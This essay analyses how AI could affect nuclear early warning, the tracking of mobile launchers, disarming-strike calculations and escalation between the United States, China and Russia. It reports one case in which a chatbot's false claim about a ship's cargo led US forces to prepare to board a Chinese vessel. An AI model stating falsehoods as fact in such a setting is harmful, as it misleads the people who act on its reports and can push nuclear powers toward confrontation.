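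Requiring radar to confirm a satellite alarm gives very strong protection against false alarms if the two systems' errors are independent. Suppose each system produces one serious false alarm a year, and a radar alarm counts as confirmation if it comes within 30 minutes of the satellite alarm. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so a false confirmation would occur about once in 17,500 years. But if 1% of the satellite false alarms had a cause that also triggered a false radar alarm within those 30 minutes, a false confirmation would occur about once a century.

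The 1979 and 1980 errors had this kind of common cause. They arose downstream of the sensors, in the computers and communications that carried warnings to commanders. Having two types of sensor helped only because officers could check with the sensor sites directly.

The rule delays confirmation because radars cannot detect long-range missiles until the missiles rise above the horizon, many minutes after launch. It can also delay or prevent a response to a real attack if one system has failed or an enemy has destroyed it. If each system independently detected 99% of attacks, both would detect the same attack only about 98% of the time. For a country that can retaliate later from submarines, these drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of far fewer false confirmations.

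Data fusion can weaken the rule without anyone formally abandoning it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that a program called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors for the North American air-defence command. Combining the data lets officers assess threats faster. But if one program combines the satellite and radar data and the officer sees only its conclusion, a fault in that program can make it look as if both sources confirmed a threat. The officer needs to see the two reports separately, through channels that do not share software.

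### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It is not a treaty, has no means of verification and does not cover AI in intelligence, warning or planning.

US policy is broader. In 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, promised Congress that a human would stay "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes this statement and section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. Under that section, it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires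 "positive human actions". The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022.

The word "informing" makes the US commitment much stronger than the Lima statement, since it appears to cover warning and intelligence. But it is unclear which actions are "critical". A program that selects which 50 of 50,000 images an analyst sees may affect a president's decision as much as the briefing officer does, and the published wording does not establish whether a human must review the selection.

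Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI in general by October 2024. It urges states to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and so reduce the risk of automation bias. This is sensible but, judging by Skitka's results, only a partial remedy. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, and a year later adopted another, also non-binding, specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against the second resolution.

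Governments made little progress at the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its non-binding declaration on responsible use, and neither the United States nor China did.

### Is a human launch decision enough?

Keeping a human in charge of the launch order rules out the worst case, a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself. It also gives someone the chance to refuse. Petrov's doubts about a reported five-missile attack show how valuable that can be.

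The Soviet Perimeter system shows that a human decision can be little protection when the person making it depends on machines for evidence. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the communications link to the leadership was dead, the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer would still have decided whether to launch, but with the links cut, would have had few ways to check the sensors.

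AI could put a president in a milder version of the same position. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect it to be used mainly for warning and decision support, and also to help update target lists. Software might classify a launch, estimate where the missiles will land, rank the possible responses and show the president the top three. Each step removes information. If the list leaves out the option of waiting for the radar report, a president with a few minutes to choose may not think to ask for it.

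The protection a human decision gives depends on how often the person would reject a wrong recommendation. If people followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, the human check would stop about a third of the machine's errors. At the rate estimated for the West Point cadets, it would stop more than 90%. Neither figure is a forecast for a president, but a president's position is closer to the students' in one important way. The cadets had already formed their own view and could compare the advice with a picture of the aircraft. A president would have no satellite data to examine and would depend on officers who had seen the same machine's output.

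"Human in the loop" is therefore too vague a standard. A better one would require that someone with authority to stop the process can see evidence beyond what the software selected and has time to use it.

### How AI could improve warning

There are also serious arguments for using AI in missile warning. Mishra and Reiner note that warning software already detects launches by fixed rules and passes them to people for validation, so AI would be added to a process that is already partly automated. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms by combining data from different sensors, and to confirm real threats sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the argument that earlier and more accurate warning would give leaders more time to consider a response.

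Saving even a little time in assessing an attack could matter. In a Russian attack on the silos around Minot, a reliable assessment that arrived two minutes sooner would give the president about 16 minutes to decide instead of 14, or 4 instead of 2 if the attackers used hypersonic gliders. Leaders would gain that time only if planners did not add steps or expect faster decisions.

The past false alarms suggest where software could help. A program could have calculated when sunlight, clouds and a satellite would line up in a way that could cause a false alarm, and marked the 1983 warning as doubtful. It could also have flagged the inconsistent numbers of 1980. Neither task requires machine learning, and a simple rule would be easier to test. The 1979 error would have been harder to catch by analysing the data, because the exercise had been designed to look like a real attack. The best way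 to check that warning was to telephone the sensor sites.

A trained network would also face an unusual form of distribution shift, because its developers have plenty of data on test launches and space rockets but none on a real nuclear attack, which an enemy would try to disguise. Mishra and Reiner report that planners have traditionally preferred systems that always give the same output for the same input and whose reasoning people can verify. That is a good reason to limit machine learning to advisory tasks, such as flagging a failing sensor, and to keep it out of the chain that formally confirms an attack.

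Several safeguards follow from the experiments and accidents. Some officers could assess the raw sensor reports before seeing the software's conclusion, as the cadets did with their aircraft. Commanders could also insert realistic false alarms into exercises and record how many each crew catches. This would address the gap in the Patriot crew's training. The exercises would have to run on equipment that cannot send data to the live system, because the 1979 alarm began when exercise data reached it.

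Leaders could also give up the option of launch on warning, or at least rule out launching on a computer assessment alone. This would remove much of the time pressure that makes people accept a machine's output. It would also leave silo-based missiles more exposed, so a government is likely to agree only if it is confident that its submarines and mobile launchers would survive an attack.

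## Whether better tracking could allow a disarming strike

An attacker would need a success rate far above any in the published record to disarm a large nuclear force that has left its bases. A small force that stays in its bases is much more vulnerable. Specialists disagree about how vulnerable AI could make larger and better-prepared arsenals.

### How many launchers would survive

If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, five launchers survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each launcher, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90.

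| Launchers | Success rate against each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most two survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 99% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 36% | 92% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% |

An attacker facing 100 launchers instead of 20 has to cut its failure rate per launcher from 5% to 1% to keep the same odds of destroying them all, so better tracking threatens small arsenals most.

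Real failures are not independent, because one good camouflage net design can hide many launchers. Suppose the attacker's sensors have a 90% chance of working as expected, in which case the attacker destroys 99.9% of launchers. There is a 10% chance that the defender has a trick the attacker doesn't know about, in which case the attacker destroys only 51%. The average destruction rate is still 95%, so five launchers still survive on average. But the chance of no survivors rises from 0.6% to about 81%, and there is a one-in-ten chance that about half the force survives.

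Shared errors therefore make both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely. The attacker would not know which to expect, because its sensors would look equally reliable in both cases until the other side retaliated.

### How much retaliation would deter

The last column of the table matters only to a government that would accept losing a few cities. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, divides deterrence theorists into optimists and pessimists. Optimists think even a small chance of terrible retaliation deters most governments. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy, so retaliation should be close to certain. Press notes nearly every nuclear state has sided with the pessimists about its own forces. China was the exception for years but is now building a force that could retaliate with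 much more certainty.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence, described to the 80,000 Hours podcast the debate over whether an attacker gains much by destroying most of an arsenal. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. For China, which has roughly 620 warheads, 10% would be 62. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

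Both views can be right about different situations. In peacetime, a president would be very unlikely to accept the loss of two cities to disarm a rival, but might do so if he or she believed the rival was about to launch its entire nuclear arsenal.

### The case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

Lieber and Press argue that states have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them, and that all three methods have weakened. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their 2017 summary, puts the chance of a US submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017.

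If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, firing one at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. If the warheads fail independently, firing two at each silo would leave about two intact, with a 13% chance of leaving none. Firing three at each would raise that chance to 82%. Planners used to avoid sending more than two ballistic missile warheads at one target because the first explosions could destroy warheads arriving later. Press argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem.

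Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the average miss allows a warhead with an eighth of the yield to destroy the same silo. A strike with smaller warheads could kill fewer civilians, which would make it easier for leaders to consider.

The argument about hiding is less precise. Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding concealed forces remains a major challenge, and their calculation for North Korea estimated how much of the road network sensors could see, not how many launchers a strike would destroy. Press's main criticism of sceptics is that they tend to show the limits of each new sensor, when an attacker would use many sensors together, after years of watching where crews go and how they communicate. The criticism is fair as long as the sensors' errors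 are independent. Press also concedes that people outside a few Pentagon offices can't measure the current balance, and that a careful state can still build a force that survives.

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green use Cold War history to argue that outside experts were wrong to assume that submarines and mobile missiles could stay hidden. Most strategists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, had made the same mistake in the 1950s, when they assumed that the closed Soviet system could hide its air bases. American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including former prisoners of war and German scientists, and had used their accounts to map targets. In 1960 Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, called the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" because crews needed six to eight hours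 just to load them.

They also think that the failed Scud hunt of 1991 is a misleading example. The coalition had not mapped Iraq's launch sites and hiding places beforehand, and Iraqi crews took orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. A nuclear force that worked this way would be slow to receive an order to retaliate. The war in Iran weakens the point about mapping, because the attackers had mapped the bases for years and, by even the lowest estimate, a fifth of the launchers remained usable. The attackers were, however, using conventional bombs.

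Long and Green conclude that a secure second strike has been harder to build than most experts admit. That is narrower than saying the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. In July 2026, Long added in *History, Strategy, and Technology* that American dominance under the sea began to erode only modestly at the very end of the Cold War. The history shows that a state can be exposed for years without outsiders noticing, but not that any state is exposed now.

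Bracken (2026) goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writing that AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and sensors in space, now makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets. Bracken's example is a car insurer's phone app, which can learn a customer's habits well enough to tell when a teenager is driving. But the customer installed the app in return for a discount, and a missile crew can leave its phones at the base. Bracken also expects every improvement to bring a countermeasure.

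### Why deception might win

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the main theoretical case against the idea of a transparent battlefield in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025) sets out Geist's two arguments in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. The first is that sensor data can be wrong, and an enemy can make them wrong on purpose. To decide which data to ignore, analysts need a theory of how the enemy is deceiving them, and they cannot reliably derive one from the data alone.

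Geist's second argument comes from computer science. Suppose sensors have found 50 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles the number. More data can rule out many combinations, but the work of checking every observation against all the others can grow faster than the available computing power.

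Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary situations may be much easier, and a program can often find an approximate answer quickly, but that may not be enough for a disarming strike. A method that guarantees at least half of the best possible result would be useful to an army hunting tanks, but it could miss half the launchers. The defender will also try to create the hardest case it can.

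The argument from deception is the better of the two because it doesn't depend on computing speed. Lin adds that the defender has an advantage because it can test countermeasures on its own launchers, using copies of likely sensors, and keep whatever works, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side designing the deception.

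Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely agree. They consider three ways to defeat a second strike (destroying the weapons, cutting the links to them and shooting down what is left) and think AI would help with all three but probably not enough. Many countermeasures are cheap, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving faster, so a defender doesn't need equally good AI. Their conclusion depends on the defender noticing the threat and responding in time. They acknowledge that the Soviet Union was slow to do so at sea.

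### Surprise in peacetime and forces on alert

Most of these countermeasures are not in use in peacetime. The blogger pimpale argues that an attack without warning is the most feasible kind, since Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. The attacker would then have to search only for the few submarines at sea and could hit everything else at known locations. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, but pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

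Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one in garrison and a 90% chance of destroying each one on the road, with independent outcomes. If all 100 are in garrison, the chance that none survives is 90%. With ten on the road, it falls to 32%, and with 50 on the road, to 0.5%. A state can therefore gain a good deal of protection by keeping a tenth of its launchers on the move, provided that searchers can't follow them much better than assumed here.

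A disarming strike would be easiest when relations are calm and the other side's launchers are in their garages, but leaders then have the least reason to start a nuclear war. In a crisis they might accept more risk, but by then the launchers and submarines would probably have dispersed. Pimpale's scenario is most convincing for a government that decides long in advance to attack and can keep its preparations secret. The arguments of Geist and of Winter-Levy and Lalwani are strongest when the targeted force is on alert. Lieber and Press's accuracy figures matter in both cases, but only for weapons whose location the attacker knows.

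### Hitting the launchers in time

A launcher that has been located can move before a warhead arrives. According to Long and Green, a 1988 analysis found that better procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. If the missiles then took 25 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be 25 kilometres away on impact, somewhere in an area of about 1,900 square kilometres. If a missile from a nearby submarine needed ten minutes in total, the area would be about 140 square kilometres. No tracking system can do much about this movement if the missile cannot change course. A parked launcher is an easier target, as long as its crew gets no warning.

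Updating missiles in flight would help, but the other side might interfere with the updates. One nuclear weapons expert told Press that if adversaries allowed such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute". The attacker could instead send aircraft or drones to follow the launchers and then fire on them. Press observes that an attack on mobile forces may take time, which would warn the crews of silos and bombers that a wider attack was coming.

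Better tracking also reduces the number of warheads a strike needs, which matters when there is more than one opponent. If the United States assigned three warheads to each of China's roughly 320 new silos, it would use 960 of its roughly 1,800 deployed warheads. If 50 Chinese launchers were also out on single roads and each required a dozen warheads, attacking them would take another 600. That would leave about 240 for Russia, whose arsenal is much larger than China's. If tracking were good enough that two warheads per launcher sufficed, the 50 launchers would require only 100, leaving about 740 in reserve.

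If China attacked the United States, it would also have to allow for Britain and France, which have promised to treat an attack on one NATO member as an attack on all. If an attacker had an independent 80% chance of disarming each of three opponents, its chance of disarming all three would be 51%. Not every ally would keep its promise, but an attacker would have to be confident that none of them would.

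### Stopping the survivors

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Press thinks improved defences create a real possibility of "mopping up" the few weapons that survive. By pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit. Four fired at the same warhead would have about a 96% chance of stopping it if they failed independently, but at that rate the supply would run out after 11 warheads. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and decoys would use up interceptors too. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Missile defence therefore helps the attacker only if the first strike leaves almost no weapons to intercept.

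Cutting the links between leaders and weapons could also delay retaliation. Long and Green cite a report that American intelligence once found a way to stop the Soviet high command's orders from reaching its nuclear forces, a weakness the Soviets apparently fixed later. But an attacker can rarely be sure that cutting these links will prevent a launch. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain instructions to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

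### What a large AI lead could change

The blogger Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the requirements for a disarming strike have been too expensive, not physically impossible. The essay compares what each side pays for one more weapon. The defence loses if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. Pimpale estimates that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country with the best AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could respond.

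The cost figures do not fully support a fall in costs to a tenth. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories and suppliers. Some of it could, since Pimpale notes that a satellite instrument costing over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand.

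A tenfold saving would also bring the $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, the price of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a winning defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, which requires a hundredfold saving. The longer essay imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. With that many, the design cost per interceptor is already small, so most of the savings would have to come from materials, assembly and launches.

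Pimpale may be too cautious about the software. The longer essay expected AI to complete programming tasks of several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The time needed for experiments would still limit how much AI could speed up research. If a new tracking system needs seven years of design and three years of trials and launches, making the design work ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to 3.7. Faster design alone could never cut it below three. On assumptions like these, Pimpale's estimate of two to five years from a sufficient lead to a usable capability is plausible if the trials go well.

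Winter-Levy frames the question as whether AI can produce a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or undersea sensors and have years to respond. But a program that found launchers in data the attacker had already collected could appear overnight and stay secret. This is the most worrying version of the AI argument because it avoids most of the delay of building hardware. It works only if the existing data contain the launchers' positions often enough.

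Other limits would remain however capable the software became. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) leaves open whether very advanced AI would end deterrence, and notes that little usable sound travels through churning seawater. AI could design a better hydrophone, but it could not recover a signal that had faded completely into the background noise. Pimpale hopes that satellite lasers will find submarines down to 200 metres, but even in clear water very little light returns from much below 100 metres. AI might also help engineers shorten a missile's flight time, but it cannot eliminate it.

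### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker can test many parts of a disarming strike separately, such as by firing missiles at test ranges and practising tracking on the other side's real patrols, as the US Navy did for decades. But it cannot test the whole attack, with every submarine, launcher and silo targeted at once, and it cannot test malware on an enemy's nuclear command system without risking discovery.

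Even testing the parts is demanding. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. After 50 tests without a failure, they could rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and at a 6% rate about six of 100 launchers would survive. Years of peacetime tracking could supply thousands of trials, but not under wartime conditions. The searchers also could not count the launchers they had missed.

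Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president probably would not, and leaders have held back for other reasons too. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns of early "hype periods", when people think a new technology works better than it does. If a leader believed that a system had a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher and the true figure was 95%, an attack on 100 launchers would seem to have a 90% chance of destroying all of them, when the real chance was 0.6%.

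## How the search for nuclear forces could cause escalation

A state that fears for its nuclear weapons may move them out of their bases, prepare to launch on warning, let more officers order a launch, or build more weapons. It may do so even if the tracking system it fears works badly, because it can't test that system. Chinese military research shows this fear, although China decided on its nuclear build-up before AI could have been the main reason. Russia's response to the 2025 attack on its bombers shows that a nuclear state can lose part of its nuclear force without responding with nuclear weapons.

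### Why a bad system can still be dangerous

Suppose an attacker really has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers. About 50 would survive, more than enough to retaliate. If the defender's planners believe the chance is 95%, they will expect about five to survive and prepare for that. The attacker may know from its own exercises that its detector often fails, but the defender sees only the attacker's satellites, budgets and speeches.

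Planners also have reason to lean towards the higher figure, because overrating the threat wastes money, while underrating it could leave their country unable to retaliate. The searching state could try to reassure them, but it would have to show how its system fails, which would help them hide their forces.

A system that works badly can also be dangerous, because it can mislead its owner. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false claim about its cargo, which brought two nuclear powers closer to a confrontation. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says that the use of AI in that case could have led to human extinction. That skips several steps, since China would have had to respond with force and both governments would then have had to escalate to nuclear weapons.

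### Chinese fears and the 90-second claim

A New York Times review of Chinese military studies, published in November 2026, cited two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing. They wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less", as Stanciuc reports.

A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 10–20 kilometres in 15–30 minutes but only one kilometre in 90 seconds, so a faster decision to strike would leave it less time to get away. However, a long-range missile would still take 20–40 minutes to arrive, so the faster decision would matter more if the weapon came from a nearby submarine or an aircraft already overhead.

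The 90-second figure is a prediction by two Chinese researchers. No public evidence shows that the United States has a system that would let it decide that quickly, or that a president would agree to use one.

It is also unclear how far China's leaders share these fears. Researchers publish for many reasons, and describing a serious threat can help them win funding. But two experts told the Times that the government is concerned too. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that Beijing sees AI making it much harder for its missiles to survive, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote that the risks are a serious concern there.

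The fear that conventional precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces is older than the current wave of AI. Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University emphasised this threat in a 2018 article cited by the Jamestown Foundation. AI adds to the fear because it could help such weapons find moving targets.

### Leaving base and raising the alert

A country that fears an attack can respond most quickly by moving its launchers out of their garages. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article published by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Wu's model to estimate how much of China's mobile force would survive a US strike. Very few launchers would survive in peacetime, but more would survive on high alert, when they would be at underground sites away from their bases. If US sensors keep improving, though, a strike in the 2030s could still leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than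 30 working warheads.

These figures depend on assumed detection rates that nobody outside the two governments can check. Still, they show why Chinese leaders might want to disperse their launchers early in a crisis. If they think sensors can follow a launcher once it is on the road, they'll want it to leave before the search intensifies.

Dispersal looks much the same from above whether a country is protecting its launchers or preparing to fire them. US analysts who see empty garages may recommend more drones and a higher alert for US forces. The extra drones would then seem to confirm Chinese officers' original fear. A detector can start this sequence if it misclassifies a routine exercise as a mass departure.

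Armed launchers on public roads also raise the risk of accidents. But a leader who knows that some launchers are safely hidden has less reason to fire them on an uncertain warning. Dispersal can therefore make a crisis more tense while making a hasty launch less likely.

### A model of launch on warning

A simple model shows how fear of tracking could affect the decision to launch on warning. Let p be the probability that a reported attack is real, C the cost of launching because of a false alarm, and L the cost of waiting through a real attack. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

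- launching: (1 − p) × C
- waiting: p × L

Launching has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)C < pL, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on how large L is relative to C.

| Cost of a false launch (C) | Cost of waiting through a real attack (L) | Probability of attack above which the leader launches |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 99 | 11 | 90% |
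| 99 | 33 | 75% |
| 99 | 99 | 50% |

L is small if most weapons would survive the attack, because the leader could still retaliate. L increases if the leader comes to believe that the enemy can find the hidden weapons, even if the enemy's sensors have not improved.

In the earlier example of a warning system, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. On a calm night, this raises the probability to only about 1%, far below every threshold in the table. In a severe crisis, a leader might already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. The same alarm would then raise it to 91%, and the leader would wait if L were 1 but launch if L were 11.

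The model includes only two choices, but a leader could also disperse launchers, wait for a second sensor or call the other government. It treats p as known, although officers would know it only roughly. It also leaves out the opponent, who may fear a mistaken attack after noticing that the other side has become more ready to launch.

The model's least realistic assumption is that launching during a real attack does no harm. Such a launch kills millions of people and saves few of the launching country's own cities. A leader who cared only about saving lives might never launch on warning, whatever the value of p. The model therefore shows whether fear makes a leader who is prepared to retaliate more or less likely to launch on warning, but not how likely such a launch is.

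### China's warning system

China has built new silos and sensors that would make launch on warning more useful. CSIS estimates that none of its silos would survive an accurate US nuclear strike today, and that only two or three of the missiles in them would survive in 2035. Firing the missiles before the US warheads land would avoid these losses. The US Defense Department said in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to make such a launch possible.

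In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom think China probably doesn't require separate confirmation by satellite and radar. They found several studies by military-linked researchers that use machine learning to combine readings from different sensors into one verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. A combined verdict can hide whether both kinds of sensor detected a missile.

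They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers were mainly concerned with avoiding missed detections, while US military analysts had different priorities. Avoiding missed detections usually means accepting more false alarms.

A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper, however, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. They acknowledge that China's rules for nuclear use are hard to assess with high confidence. Research papers show what engineers are trying to build, but the rules officers follow are secret and could include a requirement for two sensors that no journal mentions.

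### Letting more people order a launch

A force can survive an attack and still fail to retaliate if its commanders can't receive an order. Leaders who fear this may give officers advance authority to launch, much as Iran did with its conventional missiles.

China has so far preferred tight control of its nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* explains that top civilian leaders control nuclear operations to prevent accidental or unauthorised use, even though this makes the arsenal somewhat less likely to survive an attack. The Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission must both agree before the weapons go on alert. Reaching agreement takes time, which is a problem if an attack could destroy the launchers within minutes.

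Delegating authority would protect against that but add other risks. If each of 20 commanders had a 0.1% chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrong launch would be about 2%. A local commander would also have less information than the national leadership, especially after losing contact with it. No public evidence shows that China is moving toward delegation, but better tracking would strengthen the argument for it.

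### Why China is building more weapons

Building more weapons is a slower response. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, less than half of today's number, and that most were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Zhang draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always designed its nuclear force around its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building more weapons and producing the material for them. At that time it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which it regarded as close to an ally.

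After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. They wanted to be able to retaliate against it, but US missile defences and weapons aimed at nuclear forces threatened their small arsenal. According to Zhang, they decided the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16.

Some US officials and analysts suspect that China has more ambitious aims, such as parity with the United States, the ability to threaten its neighbours, or a force for fighting a limited nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says international experts are divided over whether China's motives are defensive or it wants to change the international order. Defense Priorities, another think tank, argues that China probably wants to secure its second strike and avoid US coercion, especially over Taiwan.

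These motives overlap. A force that can survive a first strike deters nuclear attack, but it may also make its owner more willing to take risks in a conventional war. China's statements don't make its motives clear. Its white paper of November 2025 says China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level needed for national security, but that minimum can rise as its opponents' forces improve.

China's silos are consistent with protecting a second strike, but they would also suit a country that wanted parity. They seem to count against Zhang's explanation because CSIS considers them a poor way to survive a first strike. However, they make more sense if China plans to launch on warning, and they also force an attacker to use a lot of warheads.

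Zhang's explanation fits China's earlier behaviour well. If it is right, China should build less when the United States limits its missile defences and its ability to attack nuclear forces, which the other explanations don't clearly predict. The United States has not tried such limits, so the prediction remains untested.

AI is unlikely to have prompted China's build-up. If Zhang's dates are right, China decided how large it would be at least two years before the first detailed press report on the Pentagon's AI projects for finding launchers. Chinese leaders already had reason to worry about precise weapons and missile defence. Fear of AI could still affect how long the build-up continues.

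The United States is responding. In August 2024, Vipin Narang, then a senior Pentagon official, said the department had begun exploring options for more launchers or more deployed warheads (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). Additional US warheads would make a disarming strike on China look more feasible to Chinese planners, even if the United States deployed them only to keep up with China and Russia.

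### Conventional searches that reach nuclear units

A country can also endanger an opponent's nuclear weapons while hunting for its conventional ones. China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile on a mobile launcher, can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) assumes that about a third of DF-26 launchers have a nuclear mission. In a war over Taiwan, US forces would have strong reasons to look for the conventional ones, which can hit bases and ships.

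If a third of the DF-26 launchers are nuclear and US forces hit them at random, the chance of destroying at least one nuclear launcher is 70% after three hits and 98% after ten. A perfect detector wouldn't prevent this, because it could correctly identify every DF-26 launcher without showing whether its warhead was nuclear.

Chinese leaders would then lose nuclear launchers without knowing whether the United States meant to destroy them. Incoming weapons can create similar doubt. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and that this may force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first.

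The same thing could happen at sea. A search for Chinese attack submarines near Taiwan would also pick up missile submarines, which CSIS describes as far noisier than US and Russian ones.

China could reduce the danger by basing its nuclear and conventional launchers separately and making them easy to tell apart. But this would also show an attacker which launchers to hit in a disarming strike.

Attacks of this kind don't always lead to nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

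### Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had hidden in lorries and driven deep into Russia. The Ukrainian security service had spent 18 months planning the operation. CSIS reports that the drones hit 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, and cites experts who thought Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. US officials' estimates at the time were much lower, at about 20 aircraft hit and ten destroyed.

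AI may have played a small part in the attack. The Ukrainian security service said some drones had switched to AI guidance along a planned route after losing their signal. Independent evidence for this is lacking, and the AI would have steered the drones, not found their targets. The bombers stood in the open at known airfields, where anyone with commercial satellite images could see them. The attack is therefore good evidence that parked bombers are vulnerable to cheap weapons, but weak evidence about AI's ability to find hidden launchers.

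Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones. Its published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on important military sites if losing them would disrupt a nuclear response. Losing the bombers did not come close to doing that. Russia still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so it lost little by waiting, and L stayed small in the launch model.

Other reasons for restraint are plausible. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no cause to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. Russia had also been using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made the attack look like part of the existing war. Nobody outside the Russian leadership knows how much each reason mattered.

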